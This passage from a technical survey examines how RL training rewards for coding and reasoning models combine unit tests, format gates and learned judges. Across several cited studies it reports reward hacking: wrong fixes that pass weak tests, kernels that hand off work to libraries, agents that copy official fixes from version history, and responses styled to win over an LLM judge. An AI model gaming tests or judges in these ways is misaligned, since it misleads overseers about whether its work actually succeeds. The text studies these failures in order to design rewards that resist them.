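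OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

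Deliberate searches find many more false passes. In October 2026, Snowflake audited tasks from three public training sets as part of Arctic-SWE, its framework for training software agents. For each task, an agent with access to the tests and the reference fix tried to write a plausible but wrong fix that would pass. The usual validation only confirms that a task's tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed this validation, 5,351 (30%) accepted a wrong fix.

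One of these bug reports is a request for the developers to follow a renaming in Python 3.11. The tests only check that the new name can be imported, so a patch that adds it as an alias for the old name, without renaming anything, passes all 20.

These percentages are compatible because OpenAI started from failures and Snowflake searched for undeserved passes. The same test suite can have both faults, for example if it requires a particular function name but never checks what the function does. Suppose a suite passes 70% of correct fixes and 20% of wrong ones. Under the log-likelihood rule, a pass then adds 1.25 and a fail subtracts 0.98. With a judge as accurate as the reward model above, the rule gives w = 0.50. A fix that passes the suite but is rejected by the judge is about as likely to be correct as one that fails the suite but is approved by the judge, so the equal-weight sum is close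 to the best rule.

Snowflake's 30% shows that some wrong fixes would pass the tests, but a policy may seldom write them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of short Python exercises in which weak tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. Snowflake's training runs suggest that weak tests do more damage on full software projects. An agent strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose tests were weak, and Snowflake trained one policy on those tasks with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The policy trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint, and after 200 steps it had passed the best score the other policy reached in 350.

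By step 250, the policy trained with the original tests was scored as solving 40.9% of its tasks on every attempt, compared with 29.0% for the other policy. Both policies had the same tasks, so Snowflake concludes that the difference comes from fixes that passed the tests but didn't work.

Strengthening the tests has an advantage over adding a judge to the reward, because the model that writes the new tests runs before training, when the policy can't yet influence it. But new tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which more than half of the tests a language model wrote as repairs were defective and rejected the reference fix.

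### A judge that can cancel a pass

A thin test suite errs by passing broken code. Suppose a suite, the mirror image of the matcher, passes all working code and 31.6% of broken code. A fail then proves that the code is broken, while a pass raises the log-odds that it works by only 1.15. If half of all responses work, a passing response has a 91% chance of working if the judge approves it and a 52% chance if the judge rejects it. The judge should therefore influence the reward of passing responses and leave failing ones at zero.

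The simplest way to do this is a veto, which rewards a pass only if the judge also approves. A full veto scores 1.35 on the J/σ measure, compared with 1.44 for the test alone and 1.57 for the estimated probability. As before, reducing the reward for a doubtful response is better than removing it, at least while the errors are random. The reward model in this example rejects 26% of working code, so a veto would withhold the reward from that 26%.

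A veto makes more sense when the judge checks for something the tests can't detect. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) in the Triton language. Their test compiles the kernel and compares its output with that of a reference program on five random inputs. It doesn't check whether the kernel computed the output itself, so code can pass by handing the main calculation to an existing library, which defeats the purpose of writing a faster replacement.

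Woo and colleagues therefore multiply the test result by a validity check. A rule-based program checks whether the code contains a Triton kernel, uses it, and doesn't rely on the library. A large language model then judges whether the kernel does the requested work. If any part of the check fails, the reward is 0. A second reward, for speed, depends on the same check and is capped at 2 so that an extreme measurement can't dominate.

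The log-likelihood rule doesn't apply here because a kernel has to be both correct and genuine. A correct output isn't evidence that the kernel computed it, and it doesn't compensate if the kernel didn't.

To see what happens without such a check, Woo and colleagues had two earlier Triton models produce ten responses to each of 100 tasks. Both models produced invalid kernels more often than the general-purpose models they were built from, so their specialised training apparently made the problem worse. The *TritonRL* model produced far fewer invalid kernels. However, its training rewarded validity, which is also what this comparison measures, and an invalid kernel that passes the validity check would count as valid in both the training and the comparison.

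### Penalise or leave out

When a policy has learned to pass the tests with wrong code, a developer can use a judge to flag suspicious passes. The developer can then either penalize a flagged response by lowering its reward or screen it out of the update.

Suppose a trick always passes the tests, and the judge flags 90% of the responses that use it and 10% of honest ones. If a flag cancels the reward for passing, the trick still earns 0.1 on average. Honest attempts earn 0.9 times their success rate, so they earn less than the trick on any prompt where that rate is below about 11%. So a 90% detection rate is not enough to stop the trick from spreading on hard prompts. A small negative reward for flagged responses solves this. At a success rate of 5%, about −0.07 is enough to make honest attempts the better choice.

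Screening is weaker. Flagged responses have no effect, and the 10% that escape still earn full reward, so screening reduces how often the trick is reinforced but never trains the policy away from it.

Experiments with Qwen3-4B on coding problems mostly agree with this arithmetic. The researchers left a weakness in the grading code and trained three models for each setting. Without a countermeasure, the models exploited the weakness in about 79% of their test responses. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced that rate to practically zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Neither reduced coding ability.

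With less accurate detectors, exploitation spread in four of the screened runs but in only one of the penalised ones. In that run, the penalty was as large as the reward for correct code, so a flagged exploit still earned 0.5 points for its format, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. The one in ten exploits that escaped detection earned 3.5 points. Exploits therefore averaged 0.8 points, and training continued to favour them.

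At the same detector accuracy, though, the penalty left coding performance about 2 points lower than screening did, probably because a false flag under the penalty trains the policy away from honest code, whereas screening only discards that code. A prompted language model was the least accurate detector, right only about half the time during training. It flagged so many responses that it caught most of the exploits, and penalties based on it prevented them from spreading, but coding performance dropped noticeably.

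### Adding a judge to software tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, combined tests and a judge for software tasks like those in SWE-bench, where both kinds of test error occur. Their judge is a 30-billion-parameter model that reads the agent's whole record of work and answers yes or no to whether the fix succeeds. Its score, j, is the probability it assigns to yes, divided by the combined probability of yes and no. The reward is

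- 1 + j if the tests pass
- j if they fail
- j − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

For finished attempts this is t + j, the equal-weight sum, so strong disagreements end in near ties, as they do with Qwen2.5-Math's reward.

On SWE-bench Verified, training with this reward gave 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. That is a difference of 15 tasks, about the size of one standard error. The results on four other benchmarks make it more convincing:

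| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The judge alone did about as well as the tests alone, which is roughly when the log-likelihood rule gives the two equal weights. Using only the judge led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues don't separate the benefit of correcting faulty tests from the benefit of having a graded score when all attempts pass or all fail, so the 3-point gain may have little to do with test errors.

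The last row of the table comes from a judge that looked just as good by a common measure, the improvement in success rate when a judge picks the best of many attempts. Shum and colleagues tested two early judges this way, and one improved the success rate by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. Training progressed steadily with the first judge but collapsed with the second. The second was worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones overall, and its scores were about a third as well *calibrated*, meaning they matched the actual frequency of success less closely.

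Calibration matters because the log-likelihood rule treats a score as a probability. If half of all attempts succeed, a calibrated score of 0.9 adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If only 60% of the attempts with that score succeed, the score should add only about 0.4. A developer who uses such scores without correcting them gives the judge far too much weight. The collapse happened without tests in the reward, so we don't know whether adding them would have prevented it.

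### Errors the two graders share

All of these calculations assume that the graders err independently, which is rarely quite true. Both a matcher and a reward model may misgrade an answer in an unusual format. Suppose the reward model approves only 50%, rather than 73.8%, of the right answers that math_verify rejects. An answer that math_verify rejects and the reward model approves then has a 41% chance of being right, rather than 51%.

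The *SWE-RM* judge is more obviously connected to the tests, because Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples with test results. The judge can hardly learn the quirks of one task's hidden tests from these labels, so errors specific to a task may average out. But if test suites regularly accept fixes that handle only the reported case, those fixes are labelled as successes and the judge learns to approve them. Its approval then adds little evidence beyond the passing test. The judge's calibration figures have the same problem, since they are also measured against test results.

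Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A developer who adds up nine log-likelihood ratios as if they were independent will be much too confident.

It is possible to avoid the assumption altogether by measuring the judge separately on responses that passed and on responses that failed. For the failures, the developer has people label a sample and calculates

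ln(P(approve | right, failed)/P(approve | wrong, failed))

This estimate replaces the judge's overall log-likelihood ratio and accounts for any errors the judge and the unit test share. A second sample provides the corresponding estimate for solutions that pass the test.

Even then, the measurement applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Suppose 30% of wrong programs pass the tests and the judge independently approves 24% of wrong programs. About 7% of wrong programs then get past both. These earn the full reward, so training makes them more common, and the policy's errors become mostly ones that neither grader detects. Independence at the start reduces the initial number of such programs but doesn't prevent this shift.

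A single response can mislead both the tests and the judge if it has a flaw that the tests miss and an explanation that convinces the judge. The policy trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues did something similar with two language-model judges. Misleading both at once should still take a policy longer to learn, because a test runs the code and ignores its comments, whereas a judge usually reads the comments and doesn't run the code.

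When this happens, the test and the judge agree more often, which looks like an improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a combined reward, the most important responses to sample are those that both graders accept, because no disagreement will flag them.

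## Composite rewards in published training recipes

Several of the best-known training recipes use a learned judge only on prompts that have no test. When there is a test, they combine its result with other simple rules, such as a format check. Qwen2.5-Math and HERO instead combine the test result and the judge's score in one stratified reward.

### Adding a format rule to an accuracy check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward is

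accuracy + format

with equal weights. The accuracy reward comes from an answer match or a set of test cases, and the format reward is for putting the reasoning between designated tags. If each is worth 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags earns 1 point, as much as a right answer without them.

DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question and used GRPO, including the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 responses are wrong and one lacks the format tags, that one gets an advantage of −3.75 and the others get +0.25. This does little harm, because the policy soon learns to write the tags every time. The format reward is then the same for every response and cancels when the group mean is subtracted.

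DeepSeek left learned reward models out of the reasoning reward because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To discourage this in DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. Unlike the format reward, this reward can take values between 0 and 1, so responses to the same prompt can continue to differ slightly in score. When their answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO enlarges these small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

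In a test on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards amplifies small differences, which may have contributed to the drop in performance, though DeepSeek doesn't report a run without the division.

### Ending a rollout at the first invalid action

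Snowflake's Arctic-SWE also uses a test and a format rule, but it combines them with a gate. The policy is a software agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The rollout ends with zero reward at the first badly formatted action or repeated tool call, or when the agent uses up its budget. If the agent avoids these failures and explicitly submits its work, the tests determine the reward, so a well-formatted attempt that fails them still earns zero.

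Many *harnesses*, the programs that carry out an agent's actions, instead respond to a malformed action with a hint and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, every token in the rollout shares the reward, including those in the malformed action, so training reinforces the mistake.

Snowflake tested its recipe on 160 tasks that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at least once in four attempts. A model trained with a sound recipe should be able to learn so few tasks and keep solving them. Two public recipes reached a reward of about 70% and then declined. One collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. The other fell from 70% to 36% within two updates before recovering.

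With the gate, the reward rose steadily and leveled off at 74.5%, but it began to collapse at epoch 42 as formatting problems appeared. The gate checked each action only after a parser had read it, so it didn't catch the many malformed actions that the parser repaired. When Snowflake passed 13 deliberately malformed actions through four public training frameworks, most of the actions still ran.

Snowflake then added a gate that checked the raw text the model had written. Training no longer collapsed, and the reward stayed around 80%. It rose to about 96% after fixes to the training system, such as using the same numerical precision to generate responses and to update the model. Because both the reward and the training system needed fixes, a developer who saw the collapse at epoch 42 could easily have blamed the wrong component.

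A gate that sets the reward to 0 after any invalid action is harder to satisfy on long tasks. If each action has a 1% chance of being invalid, about 61% of 50-action rollouts have no invalid actions. If the chance is 5%, only 8% do. A policy with poor formatting would produce many groups in which every rollout earns 0, so it probably needs to learn the format before training with this gate.

On its larger training sets, Snowflake deals with uniform groups by retiring tasks that the model solves on every attempt or keeps failing. This saves computing power, but the 4-billion-parameter model gradually forgot tasks it had stopped practising. Its average reward on retired tasks fell from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. Its score on SWE-bench Verified also dropped, from a peak of 65.0% to 55.6% by step 450. The training reward hardly changed because retired tasks counted as solved. A 9-billion-parameter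 model had almost no such loss.

The gate also doesn't catch cheating that uses valid actions. Training environments often include the project's full version history, which contains the official fix, and a copied fix passes the tests without breaking any format rule. In one run where Snowflake had left that history in place, the share of rollouts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Snowflake removed the history and blocked network access, which is more reliable than penalising the search afterwards.

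### Subtracting the cost of an attempt

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives a reward for a coding agent that can work at several levels of effort:

R = S − λ_e·C

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ_e is a penalty rate for effort level e. The reward is a weighted sum with C in place of the judge's score. A failed attempt always receives a reward of 0 or less, and that reward falls as C rises.

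Cognition sets each rate λ_e near the slope of the base model's *Pareto frontier* at that effort level's position. The frontier is the curve that gives the best success rate available at each cost. Suppose that at high effort, an extra dollar raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. A rate of 0.02 per dollar then makes the extra success and the extra cost cancel, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving a little way along the curve. To gain more, it has to get above the curve, by succeeding more often at the same cost or spending less for the same success rate. At low effort, where an extra dollar might add 10 points, the rate would be 0.10 per dollar.

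This balance holds on average over many tasks. On a task where every rollout fails, only the penalties differ, so the failure with the smallest penalty gets the highest reward. If the training method also divides by the group's standard deviation, λ_e cancels in that group, and a small λ_e no longer keeps the preference for low-penalty failures weak. Cognition uses a baseline that weights rewards by length, so its updates don't follow the standard GRPO formula.

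SWE-2 scored 50.0% on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3, the model it started from. The gain can't be credited to the reward alone, because Cognition also tripled the number of training environments and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in the graders.

Snowflake had much worse results with length penalties, which also discourage long attempts. The penalties raised performance early in training, but in one run it then fell from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates. Snowflake was training a far smaller model, so the two results may not conflict. Still, they suggest that a developer should watch the success rate closely after adding any term that rewards shorter attempts.

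### Weighted sums that include a judge

Some recent recipes do add a judge's score to a rule-based one. *CogEvol* (2026), on generating teaching materials, scores slides with

0.6·judge + 0.4·rules

where both scores run from 0 to 5. The judge is a model that can look at the slide. The rules measure its geometry, including whether elements collide and whether a table runs off the page. A slide with a geometry score of 0 can earn 3 points if the judge gives it full marks, while one with perfect geometry and a judge score of 1 earns only 2.6.

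This may be acceptable for slides, since an overlapping caption is less serious than code that doesn't run. Whenever the developers change the reward, they rescore all their earlier models, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. They became similarly cautious about evaluation after a bug sent models the wrong prompt and inflated the apparent gains from training.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that research a question and write a report. A judge checks each report against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and the full reward is

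0.5·rubric + 0.2·format + 0.2·citations + 0.1·search

If every score runs from 0 to 1, a report that meets none of the rubric's criteria can still get a reward of 0.5 for good formatting, well-supported citations and enough searching. A report that meets every criterion but scores 0 on everything else gets the same reward. The search agent in Verma's experiment gained reward in much the same way while its answers got worse.

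*V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, uses a reward that blends a 0-or-1 score for the final answer with a rubric score for the supporting statements, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. But the rubric also lists specific errors to avoid, and a confirmed error cancels both the answer credit and the rubric credit. The judge that confirms these errors is given the response and the criterion but not the image, so it depends on the criterion being accurate. If it confirms an error by mistake, a correct answer loses all its credit.

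*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 25. Some of the data also has a program that checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The developers combine the two signals 9:1 in favour of the judge, which could mean reward weights or shares of the training data.

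If 9:1 is a pair of reward weights, a pass adds 2.5 points to the total, as much as about 2.8 rubric points. A wrong prediction that scores one point higher than a correct one on three of the five qualities would then earn a higher total. If 9:1 is a ratio of data, each prediction gets only one of the two grades, so rubric points can't offset a wrong prediction.

The same recipe gives a reward of 0 when the judge doesn't return a valid score. Under GRPO with eight rollouts, if one response gets a 0 for this reason and the others all score about 20, its advantage would be near −2.5, however good it was. Leaving it out of the update would be safer, unless the response itself caused the judge to fail.

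A developer can also restrict the judge to subtracting points. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CAPO that gives every token in a response the same outcome reward, then lowers it for tokens in steps that a language model marks as wrong. The judge can't raise a failing response's reward under this rule, but it can still lower a passing response's reward by mistakenly marking a step as wrong.

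### Routing each prompt to one grader

*Routing* avoids the exchange rate by choosing the grader according to the prompt:

r = t if the prompt has a reliable test, and r = j if it doesn't

No judge grades responses to coding problems, so a failing response earns 0 even if a judge would have scored it highly. The drawback is that a judge can't help when every attempt at a problem fails, or distinguish good solutions from poor ones when every attempt passes.

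DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning works this way, although its formula looks like a sum:

reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

According to the accompanying explanation, reasoning prompts receive the rule-based reward and general prompts receive a reward from a reward model. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set has its own reward model. The language reward applies to both reasoning and general data.

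*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from Z.ai, describes similar routing in the model's reasoning stage, which covers maths, science, code and problems that require tools. Each source of problems has its own judge model or evaluation system, which returns a pass or a fail, so small differences between a judge's scores can't dominate a uniform group. The developers chose problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could, and they sampled 32 responses to each. At a pass rate of 5%, about 19% of groups of 32 would contain no success.

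GLM-5's later general training stage combines rule-based scores with two types of learned judge. According to the GLM-5 report, conventional reward models have lower variance but are easier to exploit than language models that write out an evaluation. The report also calls basic correctness a prerequisite for the other goals, which sounds like a gate or a lexicographic rule. But it gives no formula or weights for this stage, so we can't tell how much reward a polished but incorrect answer receives.

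*AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a more flexible router, which sends each rollout to a set of rules, a rubric judge or both, and converts all the results to 0 or 1. If the rule-based program crashes, a language model grades the response instead. This fallback prevents a crash from failing a correct response, but the policy might learn to trigger it. If the language model passes more responses than the rules do, responses that crash the program would get higher rewards, and training would make them more common. Developers who use a fallback should track how often it runs.

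The Kimi models, from Moonshot AI, also learn from both kinds of grader. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with rubric scores that the model gives its own outputs. According to Cognition, Moonshot trained a separate expert for each combination of domain and effort level for the newer Kimi K3, then merged the experts through *on-policy distillation*, in which one model writes responses and learns from the experts' token probabilities. Training the experts separately prevents a reward in one domain from directly disrupting another during reinforcement learning.

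GLM-5's developers found that training on one goal after another could weaken skills from earlier stages, so they finish by distilling those skills back into the model from earlier saved versions.

### A routed reward for images and text

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, Zoom, 2025) tests a routed reward called HARMO on models that read both images and text. A rule grades any response with a checkable answer, and a reward model grades the rest. About three-quarters of the 21,192 training examples had checkable answers.

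HARMO adds a format reward and a length penalty to either grade. Their policies had begun to write very short responses that were often incomplete. The penalty therefore applies only to wrong responses that are shorter than the shortest correct response in the same group:

penalty = shortest correct length − response length, limited to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum

The penalty never lowers a correct response's score. It widens the gap between right and wrong responses, whereas the earlier length rewards let short wrong answers compete with long right ones. If every response is wrong, there is no correct response to compare lengths with, so the penalty presumably has no effect.

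The table gives results on three visual maths benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model, with each score averaged over three training runs:

| Accuracy reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 21.7% | 61.3% | 39.3% |
| Reward model for every prompt | 41.0% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 42.3% |
| Routed | 40.4% | 25.5% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| Routed, with format reward | 41.9% | 25.9% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
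| Routed, with format and length terms | 44.5% | 24.1% | 68.0% | 45.5% |

Gulhane and Indurthi report gains of 7.9% for the reward model and 14.8% for the hybrid, which are relative improvements equivalent to 3.1 and 5.8 percentage points. The hybrid also appears to include the format reward, because its scores match those in the fourth row above. Without the format reward, routing beats the reward model by 2.0 points on average and does slightly worse on MathVerse. The result still favours using a rule where one exists, but the advantage is smaller than in the headline figures.

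### Balancing checked and judged prompts

Routing sends each response to either the judge or the unit test, but both kinds of prompt still update the same policy. Their relative influence depends on how the training method scales the advantages.

Suppose a test grades the responses to half the prompts and a judge grades the rest. In a test-graded group where half the responses pass, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the judge is a reward model whose raw scores have a standard deviation of 5 within a group. If the method only subtracts the group mean, judged prompts account for 99% of the squared advantages. Dividing the judge's scores by 20 reduces that share to 20%. The developer therefore still has to choose a scale for the judge's scores, even without having to decide how many judge points a pass is worth in one response.

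HARMO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Gulhane and Indurthi left out the division to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. Their formula also doesn't rescale the reward model's scores, so the open-ended quarter of the data may have had far more influence than its size suggests.

GRPO divides advantages by each group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale between test and judge rewards, but the balance still shifts as the policy improves. At a pass rate of 95%, two-thirds of test-graded groups have identical rewards and produce no update, whereas judged groups almost always produce one. If training starts with equal numbers of both kinds of group, the judge's share of the squared advantages grows from about 50% to 75%. Replacing solved problems with harder ones would help keep the balance.

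### Routing compared with one reward model

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing does better than using one reward model for everything. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run, drawn from competition maths, open-ended chat or an equal mixture of the two. Either an answer check or a reward model graded the maths, and the reward model graded the chat.

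The training runs used PPO, an older method than GRPO, and sampled one response per prompt at a time, so there were no groups whose rewards could become uniform. The routed runs divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the check's scale.

MATH500 and AIME test maths, MBPP tests short Python programs, and the last two columns measure chat quality:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
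|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 44.1% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Both, reward model for all | 78.6% | 12.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Both, routed | 81.0% | 14.1% | 59.6% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
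| Maths with check, then chat | 83.2% | 14.7% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Chat, then maths with check | 80.4% | 13.2% | 57.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |

With mixed prompts, routing gave slightly better results on maths and code than the single reward model, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was 7.5 points lower. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. The 2.4-point gain on MATH500 amounts to 12 problems and could easily be due to chance.

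Yin and colleagues attribute these differences to the grader used for the maths prompts. But they divided the reward model's scores by 20 only in the routed runs, which may also have reduced the influence of the chat prompts. To separate the two effects, they would need a routed run with different scales.

Training on chat alone nearly matched training with the check on MATH500, but did worse on AIME, the hardest maths test in the table. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some aspects of correctness. Their runs also lasted only 60 rounds and started from a base model, so much of the gain may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had, which doesn't require a very precise reward.

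The best MATH500 result came from training on maths with the check and then on chat with the reward model. Each stage used 5,000 prompts, so the sequence had twice as much training as the routed mixture. It isn't clear that the order would matter as much with equal training.

### A judge exploited on its own prompts

On prompts that only the judge grades, no test limits what the policy can gain from the judge's mistakes, so restricting the judge to those prompts doesn't make it harder to exploit.

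Su (2026) found an example by accident while comparing reward mixtures in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su trained four models on each of four sets of prompts. Maths problems had an answer check. For HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o decided whether each response was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

One of the 16 runs behaved very differently from the others. It trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, so the judge provided the entire reward. After about 400 steps, the policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

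The policy had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, 8.0% had contained it. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training curve.)

The responses had acquired a distinctive style, with headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this style influenced the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat the original model's answers without changing their content. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

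Reformatting the exploited policy's responses lowered their scores in three of four tests, as we might expect if the responses already had a style that the judge scores highly. In the fourth, reformatting raised the score by 10 points, so the policy had not learned the highest-scoring style.

Repeated grading wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the error was a bias shared across gradings. GPT-4o graded the same responses five times and accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time. It gave 95% to 97% of responses the same verdict in all five gradings.

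The two Qwen3-4B runs that mixed HotpotQA with maths and other prompts showed no sign of this exploit. Mixing may have helped, but the evidence is weak. The other three models trained normally on HotpotQA alone, so the exploit was uncommon even without mixing. At the same batch size, a run with 45% HotpotQA prompts would also need almost 900 steps to use as many of them as the exploited run used in 400.

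Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt, set its temperature to 0 and saw no further exploitation. But the new judge graded responses in both training and evaluation, so if a policy found a style that the judge overrated, its evaluation score would rise too. Checking how many accepted responses contain the reference answer is an easy way to catch this, although it misses answers that are worded differently.

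DeepSeek found that exploiting a judge can also damage skills the judge doesn't grade. In one run with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't specify whether that run also trained on coding prompts graded by a unit test.

The reward model had these problems even though DeepSeek had prepared its training data carefully. Another model labelled each pair of responses by comparing them four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pair only if the average difference was large enough. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer ones.

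DeepSeek limited how long it trained against the preference reward model instead of relying on that model to stay accurate. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 included general prompts with preference rewards.

### The recipes side by side

In the table, a "failing response" is one that fails the main test or accuracy rule. For *DEEPRUBRIC*, it is a report that meets none of the rubric's criteria, and for *CogEvol*, a slide with a geometry score of 0.

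| Recipe | Reward rule | What a failing response can still earn | When all rollouts pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | Accuracy + format | The format reward | Format decides |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, last stage | Rules for reasoning prompts, reward model for others, plus language reward | Format and language rewards, but no reward-model points | Format and language decide |
| Snowflake, Arctic-SWE | Test result, but 0 after any invalid action | 0 | All rewards tie |
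| Cognition, SWE-2 | Success − λ_e × cost | 0 minus the cost penalty | The cheapest attempt scores highest |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Pass or fail from the grader for that source | 0, unless the grader is wrong | All rewards tie |
| *GLM-5*, general stage | Blend of rules and two types of judge, weights not given | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gulhane and Indurthi, HARMO | Rule or reward model, plus format and length terms | The format reward, minus any length penalty | Format decides, without amplification |
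| Yin and colleagues, routed run | Check for maths, reward model ÷ 20 for chat | 0 | No groups, since each prompt has one response |
| *AgentOmnia* | 0 or 1 from rules, a judge or both | 0 from the rules, or the judge's verdict if the rules crash | All rewards tie if the rules alone grade |
| *CogEvol*, slides | 0.6 judge + 0.4 rules | Up to 3 points out of 5 | The judge decides if the rule scores tie |
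| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 0.5 rubric + 0.2 format + 0.2 citations + 0.1 search | Up to 0.5 out of 1 | The other three terms decide if the rubric scores tie |
| *V-Rubrics* | Blend of answer and rubric, with a veto for listed errors | The rubric's share, unless vetoed | The rubric and veto decide |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Rubric and check at 9:1 | Up to 22.5 out of 25, if 9:1 is a reward weight | The rubric decides, if 9:1 is a reward weight |
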